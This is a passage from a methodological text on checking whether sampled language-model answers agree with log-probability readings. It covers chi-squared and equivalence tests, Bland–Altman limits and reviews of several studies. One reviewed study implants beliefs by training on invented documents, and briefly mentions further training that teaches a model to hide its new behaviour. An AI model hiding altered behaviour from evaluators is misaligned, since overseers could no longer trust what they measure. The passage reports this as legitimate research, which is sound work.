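Once the single-token rates match, the evaluator lets the model finish its replies and changes nothing else. Any new gap comes from replies that give the answer after the first token, from refusals, or from mistakes in classifying the replies. As a control, the share of complete replies whose first token is A must still match the probability of A. Some models may rarely answer in the requested form. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) scored the text of the options because its models had received only further training on raw text and could not be expected to follow instructions.

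Researchers sometimes assume that the two routes agree. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) sampled answers from commercial models and read option probabilities from local ones to estimate how often the models answer correctly. They treated both as measurements of the same underlying probability. That is reasonable if a local model's complete replies match its option probabilities, which an evaluator can check on a few dozen questions.

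Next, the evaluator turns reasoning on, which calls for two comparisons. One is a check on the code. For each sampled rationale $t_k$, the evaluator records the probability $P_k$ of A after it and whether the model then chose A ($X_k = 1$) or not ($X_k = 0$). If the code is right, then

$$Z = \frac{\sum_k (X_k - P_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k P_k(1-P_k)}}$$

will usually lie between −2 and 2, provided that a fair number of the rationales leave the choice open. The other comparison is between the rates with and without reasoning. A gap there is an effect of reasoning on the choice, so the evaluator should report it as a finding instead of trying to remove it.

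Finally, the evaluator repeats the comparisons with the options in reverse order and with new wordings. If both routes' estimates change by about the same amount, the choice rate depends on the prompt but the routes still agree. If the estimates differ for only some wordings, agreement on the original prompt doesn't extend to those wordings. Both routes must use the same prompts. Suppose the model chooses candour at a rate of 0.75 when it is listed first and 0.55 when it is listed second. Pooling equal numbers of samples from both orders will give a rate of about 0.65, which disagrees with the probability calculated from log-probabilities for either order alone.

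| What the evaluator sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One token: sampled rates are further from 0.5 than the probabilities, in both directions | Temperature below 1 for the samples only |
| One token: an option with probability 0.10 never appears in 100 draws | Truncation, or a parser that misses one spelling |
| One token: both options are rarer in the samples by the same factor | One script renormalised and the other didn't |
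| One token: the sampled rate is 1 minus the probability | One script swapped the labels |
| One token: the gap favours the same letter whichever option it stands for | A missing spelling of the other letter, or a biased parser |
| Complete replies: a new gap, with low answer mass | Late answers or refusals |
| Complete replies: a new gap, with answer mass near 1 | Errors in classifying replies, or "A" used as a word |
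| Reasoning: counts differ from the probabilities after the same rationales | A faulty join between rationale and answer |
| Reasoning: both of those agree but differ from the rate without reasoning | The rationale changes the choice |
| New wordings: both routes shift by the same amount | The choice depends on the prompt |

### Testing the counts item by item

For item $i$, let $p_i$ be the log-probability reading and $r_i$ the number of As in $n$ draws. The standardised difference is

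$$z_i = \frac{r_i - n p_i}{\sqrt{n p_i (1-p_i)}}$$

Even with perfect code, about 5% of items will fall outside ±1.96, so two or three failures among 50 items are expected by chance. The evaluator therefore needs to test all the items together. The sum of the squared $z_i$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are items. The evaluator doesn't subtract the usual degree of freedom, because the $p_i$ are read directly and not estimated from the counts. If some options have expected counts below about 5, simulation is safer. The evaluator draws artificial counts from the $p_i$ several thousand times and records how often their sum of squares exceeds the real one.

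The sum of squares is poor at finding a small error that always has the same direction. For that, the evaluator adds up the signed differences:

$$Z = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - n p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i n p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

Suppose a missing token spelling shifts all 50 items by 0.03, the true rates are near 0.5, and there are 100 draws per item. Each $z_i$ is then about 0.6 on average, so few items stand out. The expected sum of squares is about 68, close to the 5% threshold of 67.5, so that test would miss the error about half the time. The signed total averages 4.2, so a test based on it would very rarely miss the error.

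### Why a high correlation isn't agreement

A high correlation between the two sets of rates doesn't show that they agree, as Bland and Altman (1986) explained in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using two types of meter. The correlation was 0.94, but the two readings for one person could differ by almost 80 litres per minute in either direction, too much for clinical use.

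A correlation measures how closely the points follow any straight line, but the two routes agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. The correlation is 1 even if every sampled rate is exactly 0.2 below the log-probability reading, or half of it.

The correlation also rises when choice rates vary more across items, even if the two routes disagree by the same amount. Suppose the routes differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10 on each item. If the choice rates have a standard deviation of 0.30 across items, the correlation will be about 0.95. For a set of closer dilemmas, whose choice rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, it will be about 0.71. An evaluator could therefore raise the correlation by adding items on which every model gives the same obvious answer.

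Sampling noise, on the other hand, lowers the correlation even when the routes agree perfectly. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, worked out the highest correlation that any predictor could reach with noisy human ratings. The result applies here if the log-probability readings are exact and the sampled rates play the part of the ratings:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the true rates}}{\text{variance of the sampled rates}}}$$

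Suppose the true rates have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04 across items. The average of $p(1-p)$ is then 0.5 − (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.21, so with n samples per item, sampling noise adds 0.21/n to the variance of the sampled rates.

| Draws per item | Noise variance | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.997 |

A correlation of 0.80 from 10 draws per item is therefore about as high as the design allows, but the same correlation from 1,000 draws would mean that the two routes order or space the items differently.

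The true rates are unknown in practice, so Cumlin estimates their variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed means. The noise can differ between items, as it does for choice rates, which are noisiest near 0.5. Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. The ceiling can matter even in large surveys. Eriksson and colleagues found an average ceiling of 0.90 for the survey means they used to score models' estimates of social norms, so about a fifth of the variance between societies was noise from sampling respondents.

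If both routes are noisy, for example because the log-probability route uses only a few sampled rationales, the ceiling on the correlation is the product of the ceilings that each route's noise would set alone. If every item has nearly the same true rate, the correlation will be close to zero however well the routes agree.

### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman proposed working with the differences instead. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the log-probability reading from the sampled rate to get $d_i$, then computes the mean $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $s$ of these differences. The limits of agreement are

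$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,s$$

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them will lie between these limits. The mean difference estimates a constant shift between the routes, and the distance between the limits shows how much the routes can differ on a single item beyond that shift.

Sampling noise widens the limits. In the example above, the limits would be about ±0.28 with 10 draws per item and ±0.09 with 100, even if the two routes agreed perfectly. To estimate how much the underlying rates differ, the evaluator can subtract the average binomial variance from $s^2$ before taking the square root. Bland and Altman's correction for repeated measurements instead adds variance back after averaging, because a doctor will usually take one reading and needs to know how far off it might be. An evaluator comparing choice rates is interested in the underlying rates rather than any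 single draw.

The limits are also estimates, each with a standard error of about $\sqrt{3s^2/I}$ for $I$ items. With 10 items and $s$ = 0.05, the standard error is 0.027.

The next step is to plot each difference against the average of the two readings. The plot can show a gap that grows with the choice rate, or one that changes sign at 0.5, as it would if the samples were drawn at a lower temperature. The two readings also have less room to differ near 0 and 1, so a single pair of limits may be too wide there and too narrow in the middle.

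Researchers disagree about what to plot on the horizontal axis. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, argued against plotting the standard method alone, even if researchers consider it more accurate. An error in the standard reading affects both the horizontal position and the difference, which creates a false downward slope. In their blood pressure data, where the two methods had a correlation of 0.83, the calculated false correlation is −0.29. Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argued for plotting the reference method alone when one of the methods is a reference.

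Whether to plot the difference between the two routes against their average or against the log-probability depends on which route is noisy. A log-probability from an open model has almost no noise, while a rate from 10 draws has a lot. A count that is high by chance raises both the difference and the average, so a plot against the average slopes upwards even when there is no real trend. With the figures above, this false correlation is 0.34 at 10 draws and 0.11 at 100. Plotting against the log-probability avoids it. If the log-probability readings are noisy too, the average is the better choice. With several hundred draws per item, the two plots will look nearly the same.

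### Deciding in advance what counts as close enough

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they don't, the routes may agree, or there may be too little data to show that they disagree. *MORABLES*, for example, scored a sample of 100 questions by generated tokens and by log-probabilities in three runs, found overlapping confidence intervals and concluded that both methods were valid alternatives. That conclusion may well be right, but overlapping intervals can't establish it, because a smaller sample would have made an overlap even more likely.

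An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two routes differ by enough to matter, and the evaluator looks for evidence against it. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference in either direction that would be too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting it before looking at the results, based on the smallest effect of interest. The evaluator then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is above the margin's upper limit and that it is below the lower limit. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the difference is probably within the margin. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin gives the same result.

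| 90% interval for the mean difference | Verdict with a margin of ±0.05 |
|---|---|
| −0.01 to 0.03 | Equivalent |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | Equivalent, although the difference is real |
| −0.04 to 0.09 | Undecided |
| 0.07 to 0.13 | Different by more than the margin |

A conventional test would report "no significant difference" for the third row as well as the first.

The margin depends on how the measurements will be used. In the single-token comparison, the expected difference is exactly zero, so the margin can be tight. With 50 items and 100 draws each, sampling noise alone gives the mean difference a standard error of about 0.0065, and a 90% interval will usually fit within ±0.02. For complete replies, the margin should be based on the study's claim. If the claim is that one model's probability of choosing candour is 0.10 higher than another's, a difference of 0.05 between the routes could halve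 the effect, so a margin of 0.05 is already large. Tomek and colleagues accept that researchers will choose different margins, and ask them to state and justify their choice.

The two routes can have equivalent means and still disagree on individual items, because differences in opposite directions cancel. Zhang and colleagues found such cancelling when they placed 10,000 tokens of meaningless words before test questions. On one test, GPT-4.1's average accuracy stayed the same to the nearest tenth of a point, but its accuracy on individual questions moved by 4.3 points on average and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. An evaluator who needs agreement on individual items should therefore set a second margin, for the limits of agreement.

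Zhang and colleagues had to correct those figures for noise, because absolute differences are never negative and so don't average out to zero. With 20 draws and a true rate of 0.5, a sampled rate is off by about 0.09 on average. They estimated how much difference noise alone would produce by resampling answers from the unchanged prompt as if they had come from the changed one. To compare the two routes, an evaluator can simulate counts from the log-probabilities, calculate the average absolute difference between the simulated rates and the log-probability rates, and subtract it from the observed average. If the evaluator then picks out the items with the largest gaps, those gaps are partly luck and will look smaller in fresh samples.

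### Levels, rankings and contrasts

The two routes can agree on one kind of result and not on another. They agree on levels if they give equal choice rates, and on rankings if they put the items in the same order, which a rank correlation can measure. Many studies, however, claim a contrast, for instance that model X is more candid than model Y.

A constant shift between the routes changes the levels but not the ranking of items, and it doesn't change the difference between two models if both have the same shift. Suppose that log-probabilities give X an average rate of 0.70 and Y 0.60, while sampling gives X 0.50 and Y 0.58. X leads by 0.10 on the first route and trails by 0.08 on the second, so the study's conclusion depends on the route, even if the items rank identically on both routes within each model. This can easily happen if X tends to write a preamble and Y doesn't.

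Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, also found similar trends but different levels when they compared GPT-5.2's written probabilities with its token log-probabilities. They estimated how strongly the probabilities followed evidence, with 1 as the reference value. The median estimate was above 1 for written probabilities (about 1.06) and below 1 for log-probabilities (about 0.80). The comparison used only 30 problems.

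To test a contrast directly, the evaluator computes, for each item,

$$c_i = (\hat p_{X,i} - \hat p_{Y,i})_{\text{sampled}} - (\hat p_{X,i} - \hat p_{Y,i})_{\text{log-prob}}$$

and applies the equivalence test to the average of the $c_i$. Working item by item is more precise than comparing four separate averages, because an item that favours candour usually does so for both models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this can help on a test of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and separate averages, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing the problems and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

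### Repeated draws and related items

The right standard error depends on whether the conclusion is only about the items tested or also about similar items. A search for bugs is only about the tested prompts, so binomial error is enough. To claim that the routes agree on moral dilemmas in general, we also have to account for the choice of dilemmas. The standard error should then be $s/\sqrt{I}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-item differences between the two routes and $I$ is the number of items.

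Pooling all the draws as if they were independent would understate that error. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the effective number of samples as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between draws from the same item. With a mean rate of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04 between items, $\rho$ is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. For estimating the average rate over a topic, 100 draws of one item are then worth about 6 draws of different items, and no number of extra draws can raise this above 6.25.

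Items can also be related. If a study presents each dilemma in four wordings and two orders, the eight prompts will often show similar gaps between the two routes. Miller gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for this clustering. On a mathematics test that translates each question into several languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, and on a reading test with many questions per passage it was 3.05 times the naive one. The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each dilemma and treat the dilemma as the unit of analysis.

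### Disagreement that comes only from chance

Some evaluators take one answer from each procedure and count how often the two answers differ. This can suggest a serious conflict where there is none. If one procedure picks A with probability $p$ and the other independently with probability $q$, they disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

For the item about the short story, where $p = q = 0.75$, two procedures with identical choice rates would give different answers with probability 0.375. On the same item, a sampled answer would differ from the more probable letter with probability 0.25, again without any difference between the routes.

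If two procedures choose A at rates $p$ and $q$, the part of their disagreement that chance can't explain is at least $|p - q|$. At rates of 0.75 and 0.45, they must disagree at least 30% of the time, however their answers are paired. With independent draws, they will disagree 52.5% of the time. An evaluator should report both figures, averaged over the items, and correct the lower one for its noise floor if it comes from sampled rates.

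### A worked example with invented data

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers want to know whether model X is more candid than model Y, so they test both on ten dilemmas like the one about the short story. (Ten dilemmas are too few for a real study, but they fit in a table.) Before collecting data, the researchers set a margin of ±0.05 for differences between the routes, because they expect the models to differ by about 0.10.

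For model X, the answer mass is 0.60 on every dilemma, and the table gives the renormalised probability of candour. For the single-token comparison, the researchers drew first tokens until they had 100 answer letters for each dilemma. This took 1,655 draws in total, close to the expected 1,667. They then collected 100 complete replies per dilemma, and none was a refusal.

| Dilemma | Log-probability reading | Candid, of 100 single letters | Candid, of 100 complete replies |
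|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 22 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 39 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 38 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 51 | 34 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 49 | 49 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 64 | 43 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 68 | 63 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 79 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 84 | 77 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 51.1 | 41.0 |

For single-letter answers, the sampled counts match the log-probabilities. The largest gap is on dilemma 6, where the sampled count is 49 and the log-probability predicts 55 ($z$ = −1.2). The squared $z$ values sum to 4.9 on 10 degrees of freedom, below the 5% threshold of 18.3. The mean difference is 0.001, and its 90% interval, from −0.019 to 0.021, is inside the margin. The prompts, labels and token spellings are therefore probably right.

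For the complete replies, the differences have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.048, which gives limits of agreement from −0.19 to −0.01. Binomial noise alone accounts for a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the underlying gap is nearly the same on every dilemma. The 90% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.13 to −0.07, entirely outside the margin, so the routes disagree on levels.

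A correlation would have hidden this, because the log-probability readings and the complete replies correlate at 0.98, the highest value to expect with 100 draws per dilemma. The rankings agree almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.96 and three pairs of neighbouring dilemmas swapped.

Because the gap appeared when the replies became longer, the researchers sort the replies by first token. The model chooses candour in 51% of the replies that begin with a letter, as expected, but in only 26% of the rest, which make up 40% of all replies. The weighted average is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.41, which matches the observed average. The researchers also check 100 replies by hand and find no classification errors.

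Model Y nearly always begins its reply with an answer letter. Its average rate is 0.39 from log-probabilities and 0.38 from complete replies, so X's lead over Y is 0.12 from log-probabilities and 0.03 from complete replies. The difference between these leads is 0.09, with a 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.13, and the routes fail the equivalence test for the lead too. In the complete replies, the 95% interval for X's lead runs from −0.03 to 0.09. The researchers can say that X is more candid than Y when both begin with an answer letter, but they don't have good evidence that X is more candid in the replies people would read.

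## Studies that used both routes

The two routes agree most closely when a model answers with a single letter and both routes use the same prompt and temperature. In studies with longer answers or other differences between the two procedures, the routes gave different levels and, in one case, effects with opposite signs.

### Answers of one letter

Jian and colleagues checked the method behind their simulated World Values Survey on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 100 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and compared each answer's share of the replies with its first-token probability. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

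$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two routes' probabilities for option $i$, and identical distributions have a similarity of 1. Across all the questions, the mean similarity was 0.980 and the median was 0.996. The four models' means ranged from 0.960 to 0.992.

Sampling noise would keep the score below 1 even if the two routes agreed perfectly. With $k$ options and $n$ draws, noise adds roughly $(k-1)/(8n)$ to the divergence, using natural logarithms. The survey questions have about five options on average, so if the routes agreed perfectly, 100 draws should give a similarity of about 0.995, or 0.993 with base-2 logarithms. On the median question, the routes therefore agree about as well as 100 draws can show.

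The mean is lower than the median, so the two methods must agree much less well on a minority of questions. Large gaps also look small on this scale. On a two-option question, choice rates of 0.50 and 0.67 have a similarity of about 0.98 (using base 2), and rates of 0.50 and 0.73 have a similarity of about 0.96.

The prompt probably explains much of the agreement. Before every survey question, it included three short exchanges in which the question was "What is 1+1?" and the answer was a single letter, with the correct letter in a different position each time. After three one-letter answers, a model is unlikely to open with a preamble. Jian and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options.

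The check covered only four of the nine models in the study's main comparison. The five it left out include Llama 2 7B, the model whose first tokens and replies disagreed most often on opinion questions in *My Answer is C*. The check also compares distributions of answers, whereas the study draws conclusions about countries. For most models, the best-simulated country scores 0.10 to 0.14 higher than the worst on the same similarity scale. An average discrepancy of 0.02 between the routes is small compared with that gap, provided it doesn't vary systematically from country to country.

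*MORABLES* compared accuracies instead of distributions, on 100 fables with five possible morals each. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was 70.0% when scored by the letter it generated at a temperature of 1, and 71.0% when scored by its most probable letter. GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.0% and 81.5%, respectively.

The two scores are nearly the same measurement because both come from the same next-token distribution in the same run. One uses a letter sampled from that distribution and the other uses the most probable letter, so they can differ only on questions where the sampled letter was not the most probable one. At a temperature of 0, the scores would be identical because sampling would always pick the most probable letter.

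The gap of only a point or so suggests that both models put nearly all their probability on one letter for most fables. If so, the test contained few items with choice rates near the middle, where a disagreement between the routes would be easiest to see. A less confident model could have a much larger gap. Suppose a model gave 0.7 to one letter and 0.3 to another on every question, and those letters were right 70% and 30% of the time. Its most probable letter would score 70%, but its sampled letters would score only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

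Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, a study of grammar. They asked GPT-4o-mini which of two short passages sounded more natural. In one, four sentences establish that a "glempkit" is a container, and then someone sips the glempkit, much as people speak of drinking a bottle. In the other, a "tropmir" is a substance, and someone chips it. Two human annotators preferred the sipping passage 94% of the time. GPT-4o-mini preferred it 60% of the time by its picks and 59% by the log-probabilities of the letters A and B. With familiar words both figures were 99%, and in three further comparisons the two methods gave identical percentages. A match this close is good evidence that the scoring code reads the right tokens, but not much evidence about longer replies.

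### When most replies begin another way

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, provide a harder test, because most of their models' replies didn't begin with the words they scored. They study how to change a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. Training a finished chatbot this way also makes it treat unrelated made-up things as real. They propose grafting instead, which trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting weight changes to the chatbot. Their main claim is that grafting does less of this damage than direct training.

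One study measured belief with seven question frames, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "real" and "fictional". On the unmodified models, the median answer mass was below 0.05 on four of the seven frames for Qwen3-14B and on five for Llama-3.3-70B. To check whether this low mass distorted the results, the researchers also sampled eight continuations for each combination of entity, frame and system prompt, at a temperature of 0.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each continuation asserted that the entity exists.

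Over 72 averages, the results of the two routes had a correlation of 0.974, with a 95% interval from 0.961 to 0.985. Each average covers one class of entity for one version of a model at one stage of training. So the log-probability route can track the sampled answers even when the answer mass is tiny. The first-token reading misses replies such as "a fictional company", which give the same verdict as "fictional". Here, the missed replies seem to have favored the same verdicts as the ones it counted.

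The levels still differ a lot. Averaging the figures over all the model versions gives these rates for "real":

| Class of entity | Log-probabilities | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Real (Marie Curie, penicillin) | 89% | 99% |
| Fictional (Sherlock Holmes, Narnia) | 21% | 7% |
| Made up for the study | 30% | 20% |

The largest gap was 27 percentage points, found after direct training on the documents, when Llama rated famous fictional entities as real 45% of the time by log-probabilities and 18% by sampling.

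Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 sharpens the rates, but not enough to explain the gap. If a single token decided the answer, the lower temperature would turn 0.21 into about 0.16, not 0.07. The scoring rule probably matters more. Nutter and colleagues normalise scores by length and count the final full stop, so for a one-token word they take the square root of the probability. If "real" is nine times as probable as "fictional", its score is only three times as high, which gives it 0.75 instead of 0.90.

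Undoing the adjustment brings the results of the two routes much closer. Squaring the odds implied by the average scores changes 0.89 to 0.985 and 0.21 to 0.066, close to the sampled 0.986 and 0.071. This calculation is rough because the averages mix many items and "made up" is longer than one token, but it suggests that much of the difference in levels comes from the formula rather than the model.

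The correlation is also high partly because pooling real and fictional entities widens the range of the averages. Of the 18 averages for real entities, 16 lie between 88% and 96% on the log-probability route, and those 16 have a correlation of only about 0.08 with the sampled rates. The averages for fictional entities vary more and have a correlation of about 0.94, even though the sampled rates are only a third as high as the log-probability averages.

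The choice of questions widened the range further. Nutter and colleagues kept 7 of 15 candidate frames, mainly because these separated real from made-up entities by more than 50 points in the unmodified models' log-probabilities. They also dropped 5 of the 156 candidate entities because Llama's probability for them was on the wrong side of one half. This selection is sensible for building a measure of belief, but it removes many of the cases where the two routes might have disagreed.

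Their main claim depends on the difference between direct training and grafting, and it holds under both sampling and log-probabilities. The table shows how many percentage points higher the directly trained model's belief in nonexistent things was than the grafted model's, just after training on the documents. The judge could also answer "unknown", for example when a reply said only that the entity wasn't widely recognised, so the sampled difference depends on how the researchers treat those replies.

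| Entities and model | Log-probabilities | Sampling, unknowns dropped | Unknowns count as "not real" | Unknowns count as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up, Qwen | 37.2 | 47.8 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Made-up, Llama | 43.8 | 59.7 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Fictional, Qwen | 24.3 | 22.2 | 17.1 | 22.2 |
| Fictional, Llama | 31.1 | 15.6 | 12.4 | 12.8 |

Every entry is positive, so grafting is ahead under all of these treatments, but the size of its advantage is much less certain. In Llama, the advantage for fictional entities is half as large when measured by sampling, and the advantage for made-up entities ranges from 25 to 60 points depending on how the unknowns are handled.

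The unknowns matter so much in that row because the judge reached a verdict on 71% of one model's replies and only 32% of the other's. The paper attributes the 32% to the directly trained model, but its numbers fit only if the two percentages are swapped. The directly trained model's sampled rate was 65.0% and the grafted model's was 5.2%. With the percentages swapped, counting unknowns as "not real" gives a difference of 0.71 × 65.0 − 0.32 × 5.2 = 44.5, close to the 43.9 in the table, whereas the paper's attribution gives 17.1. The other rows also fit only with the swap. The grafted model's replies about made-up entities were therefore the ones that mostly ended in "unknown". The default analysis excludes these replies, although "unknown" is a reasonable answer about a name nobody has heard of.

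Nutter and colleagues repeated the comparison after two kinds of further training that teach a model to hide its new behaviour. The contrasts kept their direction on both routes after one kind and were close to zero on both after the other. For made-up entities in Llama, the contrast changed sign, from +0.8 with log-probabilities to −3.6 with sampling, but the sampling figure has a margin of error of 4.8.

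### Opposite signs

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) found that even the direction of an effect can depend on whether it is measured by sampling or by log-probabilities. Rastogi gave open models a question, such as which of two films had the director who died later, along with short profiles of four or six candidates. Each model picked a candidate, named a rival it had ruled out, and stated what was missing from the rival's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again.

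If the stated reason affects the choice, adding the new sentence to the rival's profile should make the model choose the rival more often. Any edit might have that effect, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Rastogi then tried each sentence in the profile of a third candidate that the model had never mentioned. These tests make it possible to compare the relevant sentence with the irrelevant one in the same profile (a content comparison), and to compare the effect of the same sentence in the rival's profile and in the third candidate's (a location comparison).

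The study recorded the model's choice in a free-text reply, then used a separate prompt that asked for only a letter to measure the probability of the edited candidate's letter. It took one greedy free-text answer per prompt instead of repeated samples, so those answers don't measure choice rates.

Part A of the study used three models and four candidates, Part B used three other models, and Part C used Part A's models with six candidates. There were two content comparisons in each part, and sampling and log-probabilities agreed on the direction of all six. In Part A, for instance, 25 items switched to the rival only with the relevant sentence and 7 only with the irrelevant one. The relevant sentence also raised the rival's probability by 0.038 more than the irrelevant one did.

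On location, the routes pointed in opposite directions in four cases out of six:

| Part and sentence | Model chose the edited candidate only when it was the rival | Only when it was the third candidate | Change in probability, rival minus third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, relevant | 34 items | 18 items | −0.008 |
| A, irrelevant | 19 | 9 | −0.012 |
| B, relevant | 15 | 18 | −0.002 |
| B, irrelevant | 11 | 9 | +0.018 |
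| C, relevant | 51 | 25 | −0.015 |
| C, irrelevant | 36 | 9 | −0.026 |

Three of the four conflicts are weak, because the 95% intervals for their probability changes include zero. The last row shows a real contradiction, because its choice effect was the strongest in the study and the interval for its probability change (−0.046 to −0.007) is entirely below zero.

Rastogi tested three explanations on that case, the first of which was a ceiling effect. In Part C, the rival started with an average probability of 0.140 and the third candidate with 0.060, so the rival might need only a small increase to rank first, but it also had less room to rise. If this explained the gap, dividing each change by the room available should have narrowed it. Instead, the gap widened from −0.026 to −0.082.

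The rival's lead over its closest competitor also fell, by 0.040, so the result is still unexplained if the choice depends on this lead and not on probability alone. More items moved against the rival (226) than towards it (181), so the average fall in probability was not just a few large drops outweighing many small rises.

All three tests used probabilities from the letter-only prompt, so they could not show whether that prompt leads the models to a different choice. One of Rastogi's examples suggests that it may. When the inserted sentence supplied the missing fact, Llama-3.1-8B switched its free-text choice to the rival, but the rival's letter had a probability of only 0.079 in the letter-only prompt. That is less than half of what an even split over six candidates would give, and slightly lower than the 0.089 it had with the irrelevant sentence. Comparing the most probable letter from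 the letter-only prompt with the free-text choice on each item would show how much of the conflict comes from the change of prompt.

The two routes didn't cover the same items either. Rastogi counted a probability reading only if every candidate's letter appeared among the top tokens. One model met this condition on 55.4% of its readings with four candidates and 32.8% with six. A reasoning model never met it, because its first token always opened a block of reasoning. In Part C, this left about 410 items for the probabilities, compared with about 550 for the choices. The results on the two routes also depended on different models. For example, the content effect at the third candidate in Part C depended on Mistral for the choices and on Llama for the probabilities.

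The two routes disagreed again in a smaller check on two more models, Phi-3.5-mini and Granite 3.0 8B, but this time the choices moved in the other direction. With the relevant sentence, the choices favoured the third candidate over the rival, while the probabilities leaned towards the rival. A location effect that changes sign between groups of models is hard to interpret by either route.

Rastogi also found errors in both instruments. The first version of the letter-only prompt added its instruction as an extra user turn, which some chat templates accepted and one rejected. For the one model measured with both versions, between 178 and 207 of 504 probabilities differed by a factor of ten or more. None of the published figures use the faulty version. If every template had accepted the extra turn, the error could easily have gone unnoticed.

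In 17.1% of the free-text replies that Rastogi could check, the code that extracted the model's choice returned an option the model had rejected. For example, a reply might begin with its choice, "E", and then explain why it had ruled out A, and the code would record A. This error is systematic in a study of rejected options, because it counts the candidates that the experiment edits as chosen. With the faulty code, six of the twelve choice comparisons would have passed the study's correction for multiple tests, instead of four. The corrected code matched an independent rule on all 10,038 replies.

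### Scoring a sentence or asking about it

Linguists have had a similar debate for longer. To test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar, they can compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, or show it both and ask which is better. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that asking cannot replace reading the probabilities, because it made models look less competent than they were. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, describes two later studies that qualify this. Hu and Frank (2024) found that the gap between the methods shrinks as models grow, and Song and colleagues (2025) found that asking can do slightly better with large models.

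Pasternak extended the comparison to 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, testing whether they preferred emphasis in the right place. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The test used 282 such pairs, each with eight ways of marking emphasis, such as capitals, bold and italics. The string-probability method counted a model as right if it gave the good sentence a higher log-probability. The forced-choice method presented the two sentences as options A and B, in both orders, and added up the log-probabilities of the correct letters.

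Both methods took every score from token probabilities, without sampling, as in the study of shoppers' decisions. Any disagreement between them therefore comes from a difference in the questions asked, not from sampling noise or a parser.

String probabilities did better than chance for all 17 models, and clearly better than forced choice for the smaller ones. Forced choice did better for several larger models. It also produced the three best results, with 95.3% and 91.7% for Gemma 4 31B using two different prompts, and 91.3% for Qwen3.5 27B.

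Pasternak's explanation is that chatbots seldom emphasise words unprompted, so both sentences in a pair are improbable and the comparison between them is noisy. In a forced choice, the emphasis is already in the question, so the model doesn't have to produce it. If this is right, stranger markings should reduce the accuracy of string probabilities more. When Pasternak replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of punctuation, string probabilities did lose more accuracy, and the number of cases in which forced choice did significantly better rose from 5 to 12. The same problem could affect a study of preferences that scores the full text of each option, because an option may lose for its unusual style rather than its content.

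Bonial and colleagues show how a scoring rule can hide what a model has learned. English speakers avoid "the asleep cat" but accept "the sleeping cat" and "the cat that was asleep". When forced to choose between the two positions, GPT-5.4 put words like "asleep" before the noun 22.5% of the time and words like "sleeping" 95% of the time. Qwen3-32B was scored by which sentence it gave the higher probability. By that measure, it put words of either kind before the noun 0% of the time, so it appeared not to distinguish them.

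The longer phrasing was more probable on nearly every pair, whichever kind of adjective it contained, so recording only the more probable phrasing gave the same result for both kinds. But putting the adjective before the noun lowered the log-probability by 2.81 more units for words like "asleep" than for words like "sleeping", which shows that the model had learned the distinction.

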